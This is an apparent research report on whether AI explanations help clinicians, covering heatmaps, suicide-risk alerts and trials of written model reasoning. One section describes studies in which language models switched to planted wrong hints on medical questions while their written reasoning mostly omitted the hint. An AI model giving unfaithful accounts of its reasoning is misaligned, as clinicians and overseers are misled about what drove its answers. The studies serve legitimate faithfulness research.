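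Crude explanations also can't account for all the failures. In the two X-ray experiments, expert radiologists prepared the arrows, boxes and examples, which were probably clearer than anything a real model would produce. Specialists also wrote the rules of thumb in the antidepressant experiment, and clinicians who saw those rules with wrong advice still scored slightly below the baseline, though not by a clear margin. Experiments that use expert-written explanations may overstate the danger, because a real model's explanation of a wrong answer might look odd enough to alert a careful reader. Jabbour's heatmaps came from real models and did look odd, but this helped the clinicians little, if at all.

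The argument about training is harder to settle because none of the four experiments compared clinicians who had learned to interpret explanations with clinicians who hadn't. Suman Pal, a hospital doctor who wasn't involved in Jabbour's study, told The Hospitalist that researchers should study how to teach clinicians to recognise the limits of AI. General knowledge of AI may not be enough. In the antidepressant experiment, participants who said they knew more about machine learning were more confident and less accurate, although the signs of careless answering make this weak evidence.

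A short lesson could teach a clinician that highlighted bones on a heatmap are a warning that the AI may be wrong. The lesson would help less when the highlighted area or the listed risk factors are reasonable but the prediction is wrong. In those cases she needs an independent basis for disagreeing, such as a judgement she made before seeing the AI's advice.

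## Are the reasons a language model writes any more reliable?

In most of these experiments, clinicians had to interpret charts, heatmaps or boxes, and some misread them. A language model can write its reasons in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read. But those sentences may misdescribe how the model reached its answer, and in tests they often omitted something that had changed the answer. In a large 2026 study, written reasons made laypeople more likely to follow wrong advice, while the effect on doctors was less clear.

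### How written reasons differ from attributions

SHAP values have limits, but they are calculated by running the model, so they depend on what it does. A language model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Nothing in this process forces the reasons to match the computation that produced the answer, and they can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

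Suppose a hospital asks a language model to read a patient's notes and rate the risk of a suicide attempt. The model returns "high" and cites a previous attempt and a recent discharge from a psychiatric hospital. Both facts are in the notes and are recognised risk factors. But the rating may have depended mainly on a line in the referral letter saying that the family doctor was very worried, and the clinician couldn't tell this from the reasons the model gave.

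Some systems write their reasons after giving an answer, so those reasons are a post hoc explanation. Others write a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, explain that these steps let the model do more computation and can make its answers more accurate. The steps also feed into the final answer, so there is more reason to consider them faithful than reasons added afterwards. But the model can still draw on the original notes, and something in them can influence the answer without appearing in the steps.

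Clinicians may not see the model's full chain of thought. Lack and colleagues point out that many products hide it and show a summary written by a smaller model, or just a label such as "evaluating". A summary can leave out a reason that the chain of thought included.

### Testing the reasons with a planted hint

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasons are faithful by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions using it. A hint can change a model's answers even if the reasoning never mentions it. *Thought Branches* (2025) cites Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) as showing that a chain of thought can omit information that affected the answer.

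*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version of the test. The researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, for example, B. They pick the hinted answer at random from the options the model didn't choose the first time. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, so the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. They leave out cases where the model didn't switch, because the hint may have had no effect.

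*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) ran a similar test on medical questions with three commercial language models. When the hint pointed to the right answer, all three were almost always correct. The results for hints that pointed to a wrong answer were:

| Model | Gave the hinted wrong answer | Switched to it from another answer | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80% | 77% | 51% |
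| ChatGPT | 74% | 72% | Almost never |
| Gemini | 85% | 82% | Almost never |

The wrong hints lowered the models' accuracy by 65 to 74 percentage points. This drop is far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the models is uncertain because the confidence intervals are about as wide as 100 questions would produce. Claude acknowledged the hints most often, in 51% of cases, but it gave the hinted answer in 80%, so it followed the hint without acknowledging it in at least 29% of cases.

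Real medical records contain many such hints. A referral letter may suggest a diagnosis, and an old note may describe a patient as "low risk". A clinician who consults a language model may think she is getting a second opinion. If the model has repeated the referring doctor's guess and supported it with other facts from the record, its answer will look like independent agreement with that doctor.

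The test shows that a medical rationale can look complete when it has left out the main influence on the answer. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because a planted hint is more conspicuous than most remarks in a long record and companies replace their models every few months.

### When leaving out the hint may not matter

A model can also mention a hint without using it. For example, it might note the professor's opinion, reject it and work out the answer independently. *Lie to Me* (2026) therefore used three other language models to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The judges had to answer "no" if the reasoning mentioned the hint only to question it, dismiss it or check it independently. This is a better test than searching for the word "professor", but it relies on the judges reading correctly. They also saw only the first 4,000 characters of each chain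 of thought, so they could have missed later mentions of the hint.

Conversely, reasoning may be partly faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues in its subtitle that a chain of thought "can be faithful without hint verbalization". For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an answer it would otherwise have overlooked and then find a sound argument for it. The written argument would be part of how the model reached the answer, but it would leave out the hint that prompted it.

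*Thought Branches* describes several ways a hint could affect a model's reasoning. It could lead to reasoning so illogical that the same model would reject it if it hadn't seen the hint, or it could slightly bias many steps. It could also act mainly at the start, when the model frames the question, or near the end, when it weighs the evidence. To tell these apart, the researchers stop the reasoning at different points, have the model write the rest again many times, and see how the final answers change. If the answers shift sharply after one sentence, that sentence probably mattered.

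Clinicians can't run this kind of analysis during an appointment. Even when the model's argument is sound, they need to know if it used a hint such as the referring doctor's opinion, because they may already have taken that opinion into account and could count it twice. A model that passes the hint test by mentioning a planted hint may still leave out other influences on its answer.

### Written reasons and skin disease

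The hint test examines the text, so it can't show what people do after reading it. Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues tested this in *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, published in Nature Medicine on 4 August 2026. Nearly 800 people took part, from laypeople to primary care physicians, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI.

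The participants diagnosed skin conditions from images, with and without an AI's help. Laypeople decided whether a mole was cancerous. Physicians had the harder task of differential diagnosis, listing the diseases that could explain what they saw. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article by Zewe, describes four kinds of help. One was a prediction with the AI's confidence level and no explanation. The other three explained the prediction, using either similar images, a heatmap or text from a language model.

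Written reasons had the largest effect on laypeople, whether the AI was right or wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4% with written reasons, more than with the prediction alone or with similar images. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with written reasons and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. These figures are presumably percentage points.

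Whether laypeople gain overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. When the advice comes with written reasons, the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice cancel out if the AI is right about 61% of the time (0.61 × 13.4 and 0.39 × 21.1 are both about 8.2). If the two effects stayed the same size, an AI that was right 90% of the time would raise laypeople's accuracy by about 10 points, and one that was right half the time would lower it by about 4. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that wrong advice did more harm than right advice did good, and that laypeople improved because the team had trained very good models.

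Zewe also reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This may be because vague statements are hard to contradict. The statement that a mole's colour is uneven could describe many harmless moles, and someone who reads it may look at the picture again and agree.

### Did the doctors resist wrong advice?

Columbia DBMI reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave wrong advice, even when the advice came with a convincing rationale. Xu's explanation is that an experienced doctor can compare the reasons with what she already knows, whereas a less experienced person may treat them as part of the evidence.

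But laypeople and physicians did different tasks, which could partly explain the contrast between them. Wrong advice can lower a doctor's accuracy only in cases she would otherwise have got right, and there may be few of those on a difficult task. The medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians, and they deferred more to wrong advice. This supports the idea that experience helps doctors resist wrong advice, but biased predictions still made hospital clinicians less accurate in the JAMA experiment.

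Physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8% when they saw only the prediction and by 17.7% with written reasons. Zewe and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) both say that physicians performed best with only the prediction, but DHInsights notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore gives no good evidence that written reasons improved accuracy beyond what the prediction alone achieved, and it doesn't establish that they reduced it.

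Written reasons also often made laypeople more confident whether or not the AI was right, so some ended up surer of a wrong answer. Physicians' confidence, however, became better matched to whether they were correct. This could be useful because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague. A study measuring only accuracy would miss this possible benefit.

The researchers also report that people deferred more when they saw the AI's advice before forming their own view. Xu told Columbia DBMI that even physicians did this, and that deference was particularly strong when written reasons were shown first. This is plausible but less secure than the finding about laypeople and wrong advice, because neither Columbia DBMI nor Zewe gives the effect's size or margin of error. Zewe adds that the people who deferred most, and so were the easiest to mislead, had been the least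 accurate without AI.

Another study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a modest benefit for specialists. Its 76 dermatologists averaged a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so we can't tell from it whether the explanations helped dermatologists catch the AI's mistakes.

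### Why visible reasoning might invite deference

Lack and colleagues argue that people defer to a system's written reasoning when they see the system as something that thinks and also believe that it knows more or judges better than they do. A chain of thought often contains phrases that a person would use when thinking aloud, such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which encourage readers to see the system as something that thinks. That isn't enough to make them defer to it, because people wouldn't ask everyone who can think to calculate a drug dose.

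They distinguish two ways of using advice. A doctor can weigh a system's output along with the other evidence, or she can let it replace her own weighing of the evidence. The second is reasonable only if she has good grounds for thinking the system is better at the task. Lack and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and, instead of taking this as a sign of error, concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

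Visible reasoning may also make a system seem more broadly capable than it is. A person who reasons well about pneumonia can probably reason about other lung diseases, but a model that does well on pneumonia may fail on a rarer disease or on images from a different group of patients. Lack and colleagues think that human-sounding reasoning encourages people to assume a model's ability will carry over as a person's would.

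They conclude that developers should discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs, and that hospitals should limit visible reasoning in high-stakes settings. They accept that a chain of thought can be useful inside a system, where it may improve accuracy. They also argue that even perfectly faithful reasoning wouldn't ensure that clinicians reject wrong answers, which fits the results of the JAMA experiment.

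The recommendation goes further than the paper's evidence. The paper is a conceptual argument with no new experiment, and it says that a chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference. Xu and colleagues' results support the theory for laypeople, but much less clearly for physicians. A direct test would give clinicians the same right and wrong answers with and without a visible chain of thought, and compare how often they followed the right and wrong answers in each condition.

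### Asking questions instead of reading a chart

A language model can also help clinicians use explanations that it didn't write. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, built a chat assistant for a model that predicts heart disease. A clinician types a question, such as which factor contributed most to a patient's prediction. The language model selects the calculation needed to answer it, and ordinary software runs the calculation and displays the result in a fixed template. The calculations include SHAP, counterfactuals and "what-if" predictions, in which the user changes a value and sees the new prediction.

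The language model never receives the results, so it can't misreport them, but it can still choose the wrong calculation. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 requests, and the models chose the right calculation with the right details for 72% to 90% of them. When a request didn't say which patient it was about, two of the models sometimes picked patient 0 or patient 1 without telling the user. A clinician could then read an accurate explanation of the prediction for a different patient. The assistant lists the calculations it is running, which gives her a chance to notice the mistake.

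The team compared the assistant with a conventional dashboard that offered the same explanations of the same heart disease model. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five submissions during quality control, leaving a radiotherapist and four students or trainees. With so few people, the results can only suggest where each design might cause problems.

All five participants could find a patient's prediction and see how it changed when they altered one value, whichever tool they used. The tools' results differed most when participants had to name the factor that contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five answered correctly with the assistant, which gave only the explanation for that patient. With the dashboard, all five instead named the factor that mattered most across all patients, because the dashboard showed the global and local explanations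 side by side. For a suicide risk flag, the same confusion could lead a clinician to discuss a risk factor that had little to do with her patient's score.

The assistant caused a different confusion for one participant, who was asked to describe the model that made the predictions and instead described the language model that ran the chat. The heart disease predictions came from a small decision tree that a person could read directly. All three participants who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined the chat with the dashboard.

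### What a clinician can do with written reasons

The best case for written reasons is that they can help a clinician even if they aren't faithful. A rationale includes claims about the patient as well as about the model, and the clinician can check the claims about the patient. If the rationale mentions that the patient left a psychiatric hospital three weeks ago, the clinician can check the record. She may find that the date is wrong or learn about a discharge she had missed, and either is useful to know whether or not the discharge affected the model's rating.

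Used this way, the text is like a colleague's argument about a case. The clinician judges it by whether the facts are true and support the conclusion, without needing to know what first gave the colleague the idea. A SHAP chart is less useful here because it gives each factor a number but doesn't connect the factors in an argument. Physicians' better-matched confidence in Xu and colleagues' study is some evidence that experienced doctors can use written reasons this way.

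Checking the facts in a rationale has limits, however, because every statement can be true while the rationale is one-sided. A model that has rated a patient as high-risk may list the previous attempt and the recent discharge but leave out two years of stable treatment. The clinician would find both facts in the record and might stop there. To catch the omission, she would have to read the parts of the record that the rationale leaves out, which would take up much of the time it was supposed to save.

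She can also question the model, which she can't do with a printed chart. But if she asks why it rated the patient as high-risk, its reply is more generated text and may be no more faithful than the first rationale. A counterfactual question, such as whether the rating would change without the recent discharge, is more useful, but only if the software reruns the model to answer it, because an answer the language model writes without a rerun may be wrong too.

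<!-- Note to the editor: this section does not use S3, the preprint of the skin-lesion study. The journal page refused access with an instruction not to look for the text elsewhere, and the researcher left the decision on using the preprint to you. The study is therefore reported from S8 to S11, not from the primary paper as the brief asked. Participant numbers by group, unaided accuracy, and the size and significance of the order effect are missing as a result and can be added if you approve S3. -->

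## What has happened when AI was used in suicide prevention and mental health care?

Most of the experiments so far used fictional patients or old scans. Several American health systems have used suicide risk models with real patients, and researchers have measured how clinicians responded. In one trial, a pop-up alert led to far more risk assessments than a note at the side of the screen. In a programme for veterans, recorded suicide attempts fell, but researchers found no change in deaths. None of these studies tested whether clinicians respond better when they can see an explanation of the model's output.

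### A pop-up alert or a note in the side panel

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, report what they believe is the first randomised trial of software that uses a suicide risk model to prompt clinicians. The trial ran for six months from August 2022 in three neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, raise suicide risk, but not all of these clinics routinely asked every patient about suicide.

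When a patient checked in, the model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days from diagnoses, medicines, earlier visits and demographic details. If the estimate was 2% or higher, the software randomly selected one of two notices, either a pop-up alert that interrupted the clinician or the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a panel at the side of the screen. Hovering over those words opened the same alert. According to the trial's preprint, *Randomized Controlled Comparative Effectiveness Trial of Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians had asked for something they could return to when they were ready to act.

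The alert seems to have given clinicians little information about why the model had flagged the patient. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide*, the alert described the patient's risk. Neither the entry nor the main text of the paper mentions patient-specific reasons, such as a list of the factors that raised the score. Clinicians who chose to disagree with the alert had to give reasons. Their other options were to record a standard suicide risk questionnaire, agree to assess the patient another way, say that someone had already assessed the patient, or dismiss the alert.

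The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, with these results:

| | Pop-up alert | Side panel |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Clinicians decided to assess the patient about 11 times as often with the pop-up. The odds of that decision were 17.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8). Walsh and colleagues describe this ratio of odds as an 18-fold higher rate.

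The 42% is based on what clinicians clicked, and the notes for 58 of those 121 visits contained no assessment. Some clinicians may have asked the patient without writing it down, and others may have clicked just to clear the screen. The 22% with a documented assessment is a safer figure, and it is still about six times the figure for the side panel.

In the previous year, when there were no alerts, clinicians documented an assessment at 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The side panel therefore did no better than no alert, and perhaps worse, possibly because the software randomised visits, so the same clinician could get a pop-up for one patient and a panel for the next. Clinicians who were used to pop-ups may have been reassured when none appeared. If so, a panel might work somewhat better in a clinic that had never used pop-ups.

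Both groups had the same model and the same alert, so the trial is strong evidence that how a hospital delivers a flag changes what clinicians do. It doesn't test explanations, because even if the alert had listed reasons, both groups would have had access to them, and nobody could have separated their effect from that of the interruption.

The trial was also too small to show whether alerts prevent suicide attempts, and the hospital recorded no attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group in the 30 days after a visit. This is surprising, because the model's average estimate of about 3.4% implies roughly 19 attempts among the 561 patients. In earlier testing, one in 23 flagged patients later reported suicidal thoughts, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which would have meant about 24 patients here. The extra assessments can't explain the difference, since clinicians assessed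 hardly anyone in the side-panel group. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk for neurology patients, or the records missed events such as treatment at another hospital.

Clinicians who see too many pop-ups start to ignore them. The preprint estimates that the model produced four to six prompts a day, compared with about 60 if the clinics had screened everyone. But the study covered three clinics for six months, so it can't show whether doctors would still respond after several years, or if every department had its own alerts.

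### A flag on the appointment schedule

Kaiser Permanente Washington, a large health system, had tried a less intrusive flag in its mental health service. Patients already filled in a questionnaire before each visit, and if they reported frequent thoughts of self-harm, the record system prompted the clinician to complete a fuller suicide risk assessment. The new flag appeared on the clinician's schedule and prompted the same assessment whenever a model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 90 days at 3% or more, whatever the patient had reported.

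Richards, Yarborough and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care*, examined 4,789 visits between December 2019 and March 2020, of which the model flagged 161:

| What the patient reported before the flagged visit | Visits | Assessment completed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent thoughts of self-harm | 57 | 54 (95%) |
| No thoughts of self-harm, or infrequent ones | 75 | 10 (13%) |
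| No answer | 29 | 1 (3%) |

At the visits in the first row, the older procedure already required an assessment. The flag was the only prompt for an assessment at the other 104 visits, and clinicians completed one at 11 of them. Richards and colleagues conclude that the flag "was not effective".

Poor visibility is at least as likely as the lack of reasons to explain why the flag had little effect. The older prompt appeared in the patient's record, but clinicians had to set up their schedule to display the flag, so some may never have seen it. The Vanderbilt side panel also had little effect, which supports this explanation. The lack of reasons may still have mattered, because the flag gave clinicians only the result of a calculation, not a reason to act such as a patient saying she often thinks of harming herself.

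The flag was meant to find patients whom the questionnaire missed, but clinicians didn't assess most of these patients. The study had no comparison group without flags, so some of the 11 assessments might have happened anyway.

Richards and colleagues also interviewed eight clinicians and 20 patients. Both groups doubted the flag's accuracy and worried about access to care. The clinicians were concerned about their liability once they knew a patient was at risk. The patients feared that being flagged could lead to coercive care. These fears can reinforce each other, because a clinician who worries about blame may choose the more forceful response that patients fear.

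In *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (2022), a related interview study, most patients favoured using health records to predict suicide risk. Many of those who were reluctant had had bad experiences of mental health care, particularly coercive treatment. Some patients also worried that talking about suicide could bring on suicidal thoughts, but the study cites a review which found that it may reduce them. Listing the reasons for a score would do little for a patient who is afraid of what the clinician will do next. She would need to know what the clinician might do and whether she can refuse it.

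### Contacting veterans at the highest risk

The US Veterans Health Administration began using its REACH VET programme nationally in 2017. Every month, a model selects the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted suicide risk, so the programme doesn't rely on a clinician noticing a flag during an appointment. The model selected about 6,800 patients a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*.

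*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes how clinicians follow up with the selected patients. A coordinator at the facility sees these patients on a dashboard and informs their clinicians. Each clinician reviews the patient's treatment, contacts the patient, and may offer a safety plan, closer monitoring or help with coping. The clinician therefore has a procedure to follow and doesn't have to decide everything during an appointment about something else. McCarthy and colleagues don't say whether the dashboard gives reasons for a patient's score.

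It took time for facilities to follow the procedure. In March 2017, staff tried to contact 43% of the patients identified and reached 32%. By December 2018 they were trying to contact 86% and reaching 61%.

Measuring the effect is difficult because patients often enter the top 0.1% after a crisis, and their risk tends to fall afterwards even if nobody does anything new. McCarthy and colleagues therefore applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to find patients who would have been selected. They also looked at patients just below the cut-off in both periods. For each group, they compared the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt in the six months before and after the model identified them:

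| Period | Change in top 0.1% | Change in the group just below (top 0.3% to 0.1%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole 10-point fall to the programme, but accounting for the comparison groups reduces the estimate to 2 percentage points. After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues estimated a 5-point reduction (95% confidence interval 3 to 6), which is the result they emphasise. It is odd that the adjustment made such a difference, since the top groups in the two periods had almost the same average age and were both about 93% to 94% male. The groups' attempt rates had also followed slightly different trends before the model identified them. The programme probably coincided with fewer recorded attempts,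 but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

Psychiatric admissions and emergency visits also fell slightly more than expected from the comparison groups. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' Boston focus groups had worried that risk models would increase hospital admissions, but they were imagining alerts in a hospital, where admission is an obvious response. REACH VET gives clinicians several milder options.

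The latest evaluation, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025), followed patients for up to two years and found no clear effect on suicide deaths. Based on the comparison groups, the suicide rate was 0.92 times what it would otherwise have been over 24 months (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24) and 1.25 times over 12 months (0.94 to 1.67). These results are compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or some harm. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year.

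They also suggest that the programme may work better for some patients than others. People who die by suicide are more often male, older and physically ill than people who survive an attempt, so a programme could prevent attempts without preventing many deaths. The model missed about 98% of the VA patients who died by suicide, according to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*. If the programme reached so few of these people, it could have only a small effect on total deaths, even if it were very effective.

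### Does it help to tell doctors more about the tool?

Researchers have varied how much doctors know about a mental health tool, but only with fictional patients. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 420 American family and internal medicine physicians about an imaginary system called MedAssist. The system advised them on whether to prescribe an antidepressant or whether to refer a patient for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers randomly varied the type of decision, the system's recommendation, and how much information the physicians got about the system.

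The extra information didn't measurably change the physicians' confidence in their decision, their view of whether MedAssist had improved the patient's care, or their answers about trust, risks and benefits, and willingness to use the tool. In an earlier study by the same team, a slightly longer description made patients more comfortable with a similar system. Kim and colleagues suggest that physicians who already have too much to read may get little from more text.

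This experiment tested information about a tool, not the reasons for a recommendation about one patient, so its result is more relevant to the general descriptions that the FDA recommends than to a feature attribution. It measured what physicians said they thought and would do, and didn't score their decisions as right or wrong. Only about 4% of the 10,000 physicians in the original sample took part, and they answered between May 2023 and January 2024, when fewer doctors had used AI at work.

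The type of decision seemed to matter more. Physicians deciding about a prescription trusted MedAssist less to give consistent recommendations, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and said they relied more on their own examination. The differences were small, and some may be due to chance because the researchers tested many such outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

Physicians who had used AI before or knew a lot about it agreed more strongly that MedAssist had improved their confidence and contributed to their decision, but they didn't report more trust in the tool. Kim and colleagues recommend training in AI based on these results, although they didn't assign any physicians to gain experience with AI. Physicians who choose to use AI may already have been more inclined to find it helpful.

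### How five psychologists came to trust a model

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for an online therapy clinic in Denmark. The psychologists tried a model that uses questionnaire answers to suggest treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia.

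The model is partly interpretable. It combines the answers to each questionnaire into a score, much as a psychologist would. A formula then turns the scores and some demographic details into a probability for each treatment. To show how uncertain these probabilities are, the software runs the model 100 times, leaving out a random 5% of its internal connections each time, and displays the spread of the results. The screen also lists the factors for and against each treatment.

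Kelly and colleagues describe trust as developing in stages. The psychologists first hoped the model would save time. They then tried to work out how it reached its suggestions, considered the risks, and decided when they would be willing to rely on it. The spread of the results helped them most, although several confused the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty".

One invented patient had low questionnaire totals, and the model suggested treatment for a specific phobia. The explanation showed that the main reason was the patient's own statement that he had a phobia. This surprised several psychologists, and some said they had missed his statement. They could then check it in the record.

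But much of the psychologists' trust came from agreeing with the model. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", and acknowledged that both could be wrong. The model was trained on treatment choices made by psychologists at the same clinic, so its recommendations were likely to match theirs and could have repeated their mistakes. The interviews didn't include a version without explanations or test whether anyone would notice bad advice. In the antidepressant experiment, explanations had not protected clinicians from bad advice.

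The psychologists would let the model send straightforward applicants on to an interview, but not reject anyone or make a diagnosis. They also wanted to know that it took suicide risk into account. All five objected that it couldn't read what applicants had written in their own words, where a psychologist might find signs of danger that the questionnaire scores didn't show. Because the existing model didn't use this text, no explanation of its output could reveal those signs.

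### A trial of suicide flags with and without reasons

None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to see the same suicide risk flags with or without the model's reasons, and there may be no such trial. Walsh and colleagues knew of no earlier randomised trial of any model-based prompt for suicide prevention, so a trial that tested the effect of showing reasons would probably be very recent.

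A good trial would use one model, one cut-off and one type of pop-up. One group of clinicians would see only the flag and a recommended next step, and another would also see the main reasons for the patient's score. A third group would get no flags, because researchers still need to establish whether the models help at all. In 2022, *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* reported no evidence that the models added anything to routine screening.

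The researchers should randomise clinicians or whole clinics instead of visits. A doctor who sees the AI's reasons for one patient may start to guess them for the next, which would make the groups more alike.

Studies would need to measure trust, behaviour and correctness separately. A short questionnaire could measure trust. Patient records would show whether clinicians assessed the patient, wrote a safety plan or arranged an admission. Correctness is harder to measure, because most flagged patients will never attempt suicide, whatever the clinician does. An independent interviewer who doesn't know what the clinician saw or decided could assess every flagged patient after the visit. The interviewer would have to alert the clinic about anyone in danger, and the interview itself might help some patients, but the assessments would show whether the AI's reasons led clinicians to respond more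 to patients with suicidal thoughts or to everyone.

Researchers could also check the record entries behind each list of reasons, since some flags would be based on mistaken entries. If explanations work as a check on the model, clinicians who see the reasons should discount those mistaken flags more often than clinicians who don't, and still act on the others. The trial should also record involuntary admissions and ask patients how the clinician treated them, since a more persuasive flag could make coercion more common.

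A trial of clinicians' behaviour would be practical. If clinicians who saw only the pop-up assessed 42% of flagged patients, as at Vanderbilt, the trial would need about 390 visits per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 52%. Randomising clinicians would increase that number, but a few hospitals could still complete the trial within a year or two.

A trial that measured suicide attempts would need to be far larger. If 2% of flagged patients would harm themselves within six months, and showing clinicians the reasons for the flag reduced this to 1.6%, detecting the difference would take about 17,300 patients in each group. At the rate the three Vanderbilt clinics flagged visits, recruiting both groups would take almost 30 years, so only a very large health system, or many working together, could run the trial.

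## What helps clinicians rely on AI appropriately, if explanations alone do not?

A hospital that installs a model now can't wait for trials of that size. It could make clinicians decide before they see the model's advice, show them how uncertain the model is, teach them about its mistakes, or redesign the explanations with their help. Some of these remedies look promising, but much of the evidence comes from laypeople or from clinicians' ratings, and few experiments have tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice.

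### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see an AI's recommendation first may never form their own opinion. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by interrupting automatic acceptance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions on laypeople. In one, people made a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, in another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. These participants relied on wrong recommendations less than people who got explanations without cognitive forcing.

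But participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most, according to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found these versions frustrating or cumbersome. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that cognitive forcing also made people follow correct recommendations less. If forcing leads a clinician to catch four more of an AI's errors but reject eight more of its correct answers, she ends up less accurate. People who enjoy mental effort, described as having a high need for cognition, benefited most, so the method may do little for those who don't.

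However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, a task closer to suicide prevention, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The study had 373 participants.

There is little evidence from clinicians on whether they should see the AI's advice before or after making their own assessment, and it is mixed. Jackson and colleagues found one study that varied the order, and clinicians performed better when they saw the advice first. In the 2026 skin-disease study, seeing the advice first made people defer to it more. These results are compatible if the AI is usually better than the clinicians, because deferring to it then improves their accuracy. Clinicians who decide first may also stick to their decision when they shouldn't. Jackson and colleagues cite two tools used in real hospitals. Clinicians rejected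 the tools' recommendations when these conflicted with their initial judgement, and patients did no better.

*Suicide Risk Assessments*, a critique of risk tools, argues that a high-risk rating can become an anchor, a first piece of information that people weigh too heavily, when a clinician is unsure whether to restrict someone's liberty. This is a reason to withhold a suicide risk score until she has assessed the patient herself. But a flag is supposed to prompt a question she wouldn't otherwise have asked, and it can't do that if she sees it only afterwards. The software could instead ask her to assess suicide risk and show the score only after she has recorded her judgement. The request itself would still suggest a raised risk, unless the hospital also sent it for some randomly chosen patients whom the model hadn't flagged.

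### Using the AI as a later check

Kraft and colleagues tested something similar with eight professional sleep scorers and a real model that made many mistakes. The scorers either saw the AI's suggestions from the start or scored the recording themselves first and then used the suggestions to check their work.

The timing of the AI's help seemed to matter for the total number of arousals counted, which doctors use in diagnosis. Scorers undercounted in both arrangements, relative to the clinical standard used to train the AI, but by about 24 percentage points less when they used the AI as a later check. Checking took a median of 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without, compared with 36 and 18 when the AI helped from the start. Six of the eight scorers preferred help from the start.

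Each combination of timing and explanation used a different patient's recording, so some of these differences may come from the recordings. The same problem affects the 30% advantage for explanations described earlier, although the researchers partly allowed for it by comparing the scorers' results with the AI's own score on each recording.

The later check did not improve the scorers' performance against the second standard, the consensus of several scorers. The average F1 score, which combines the share of real arousals a scorer finds with the share of the scorer's marks that are correct, was 0.57 both before and after the check. Each scorer ended up with about 13 more correct marks on average, but also about 34 more incorrect ones. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the scorers generally couldn't tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones.

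That may be a little harsh. The researchers built the consensus mainly from the scorers' unaided work, so a real arousal that most of them had missed would count as the AI's mistake. Still, the scorers had already committed to an answer, and they then added many marks and deleted hardly any.

### Offering options instead of instructions

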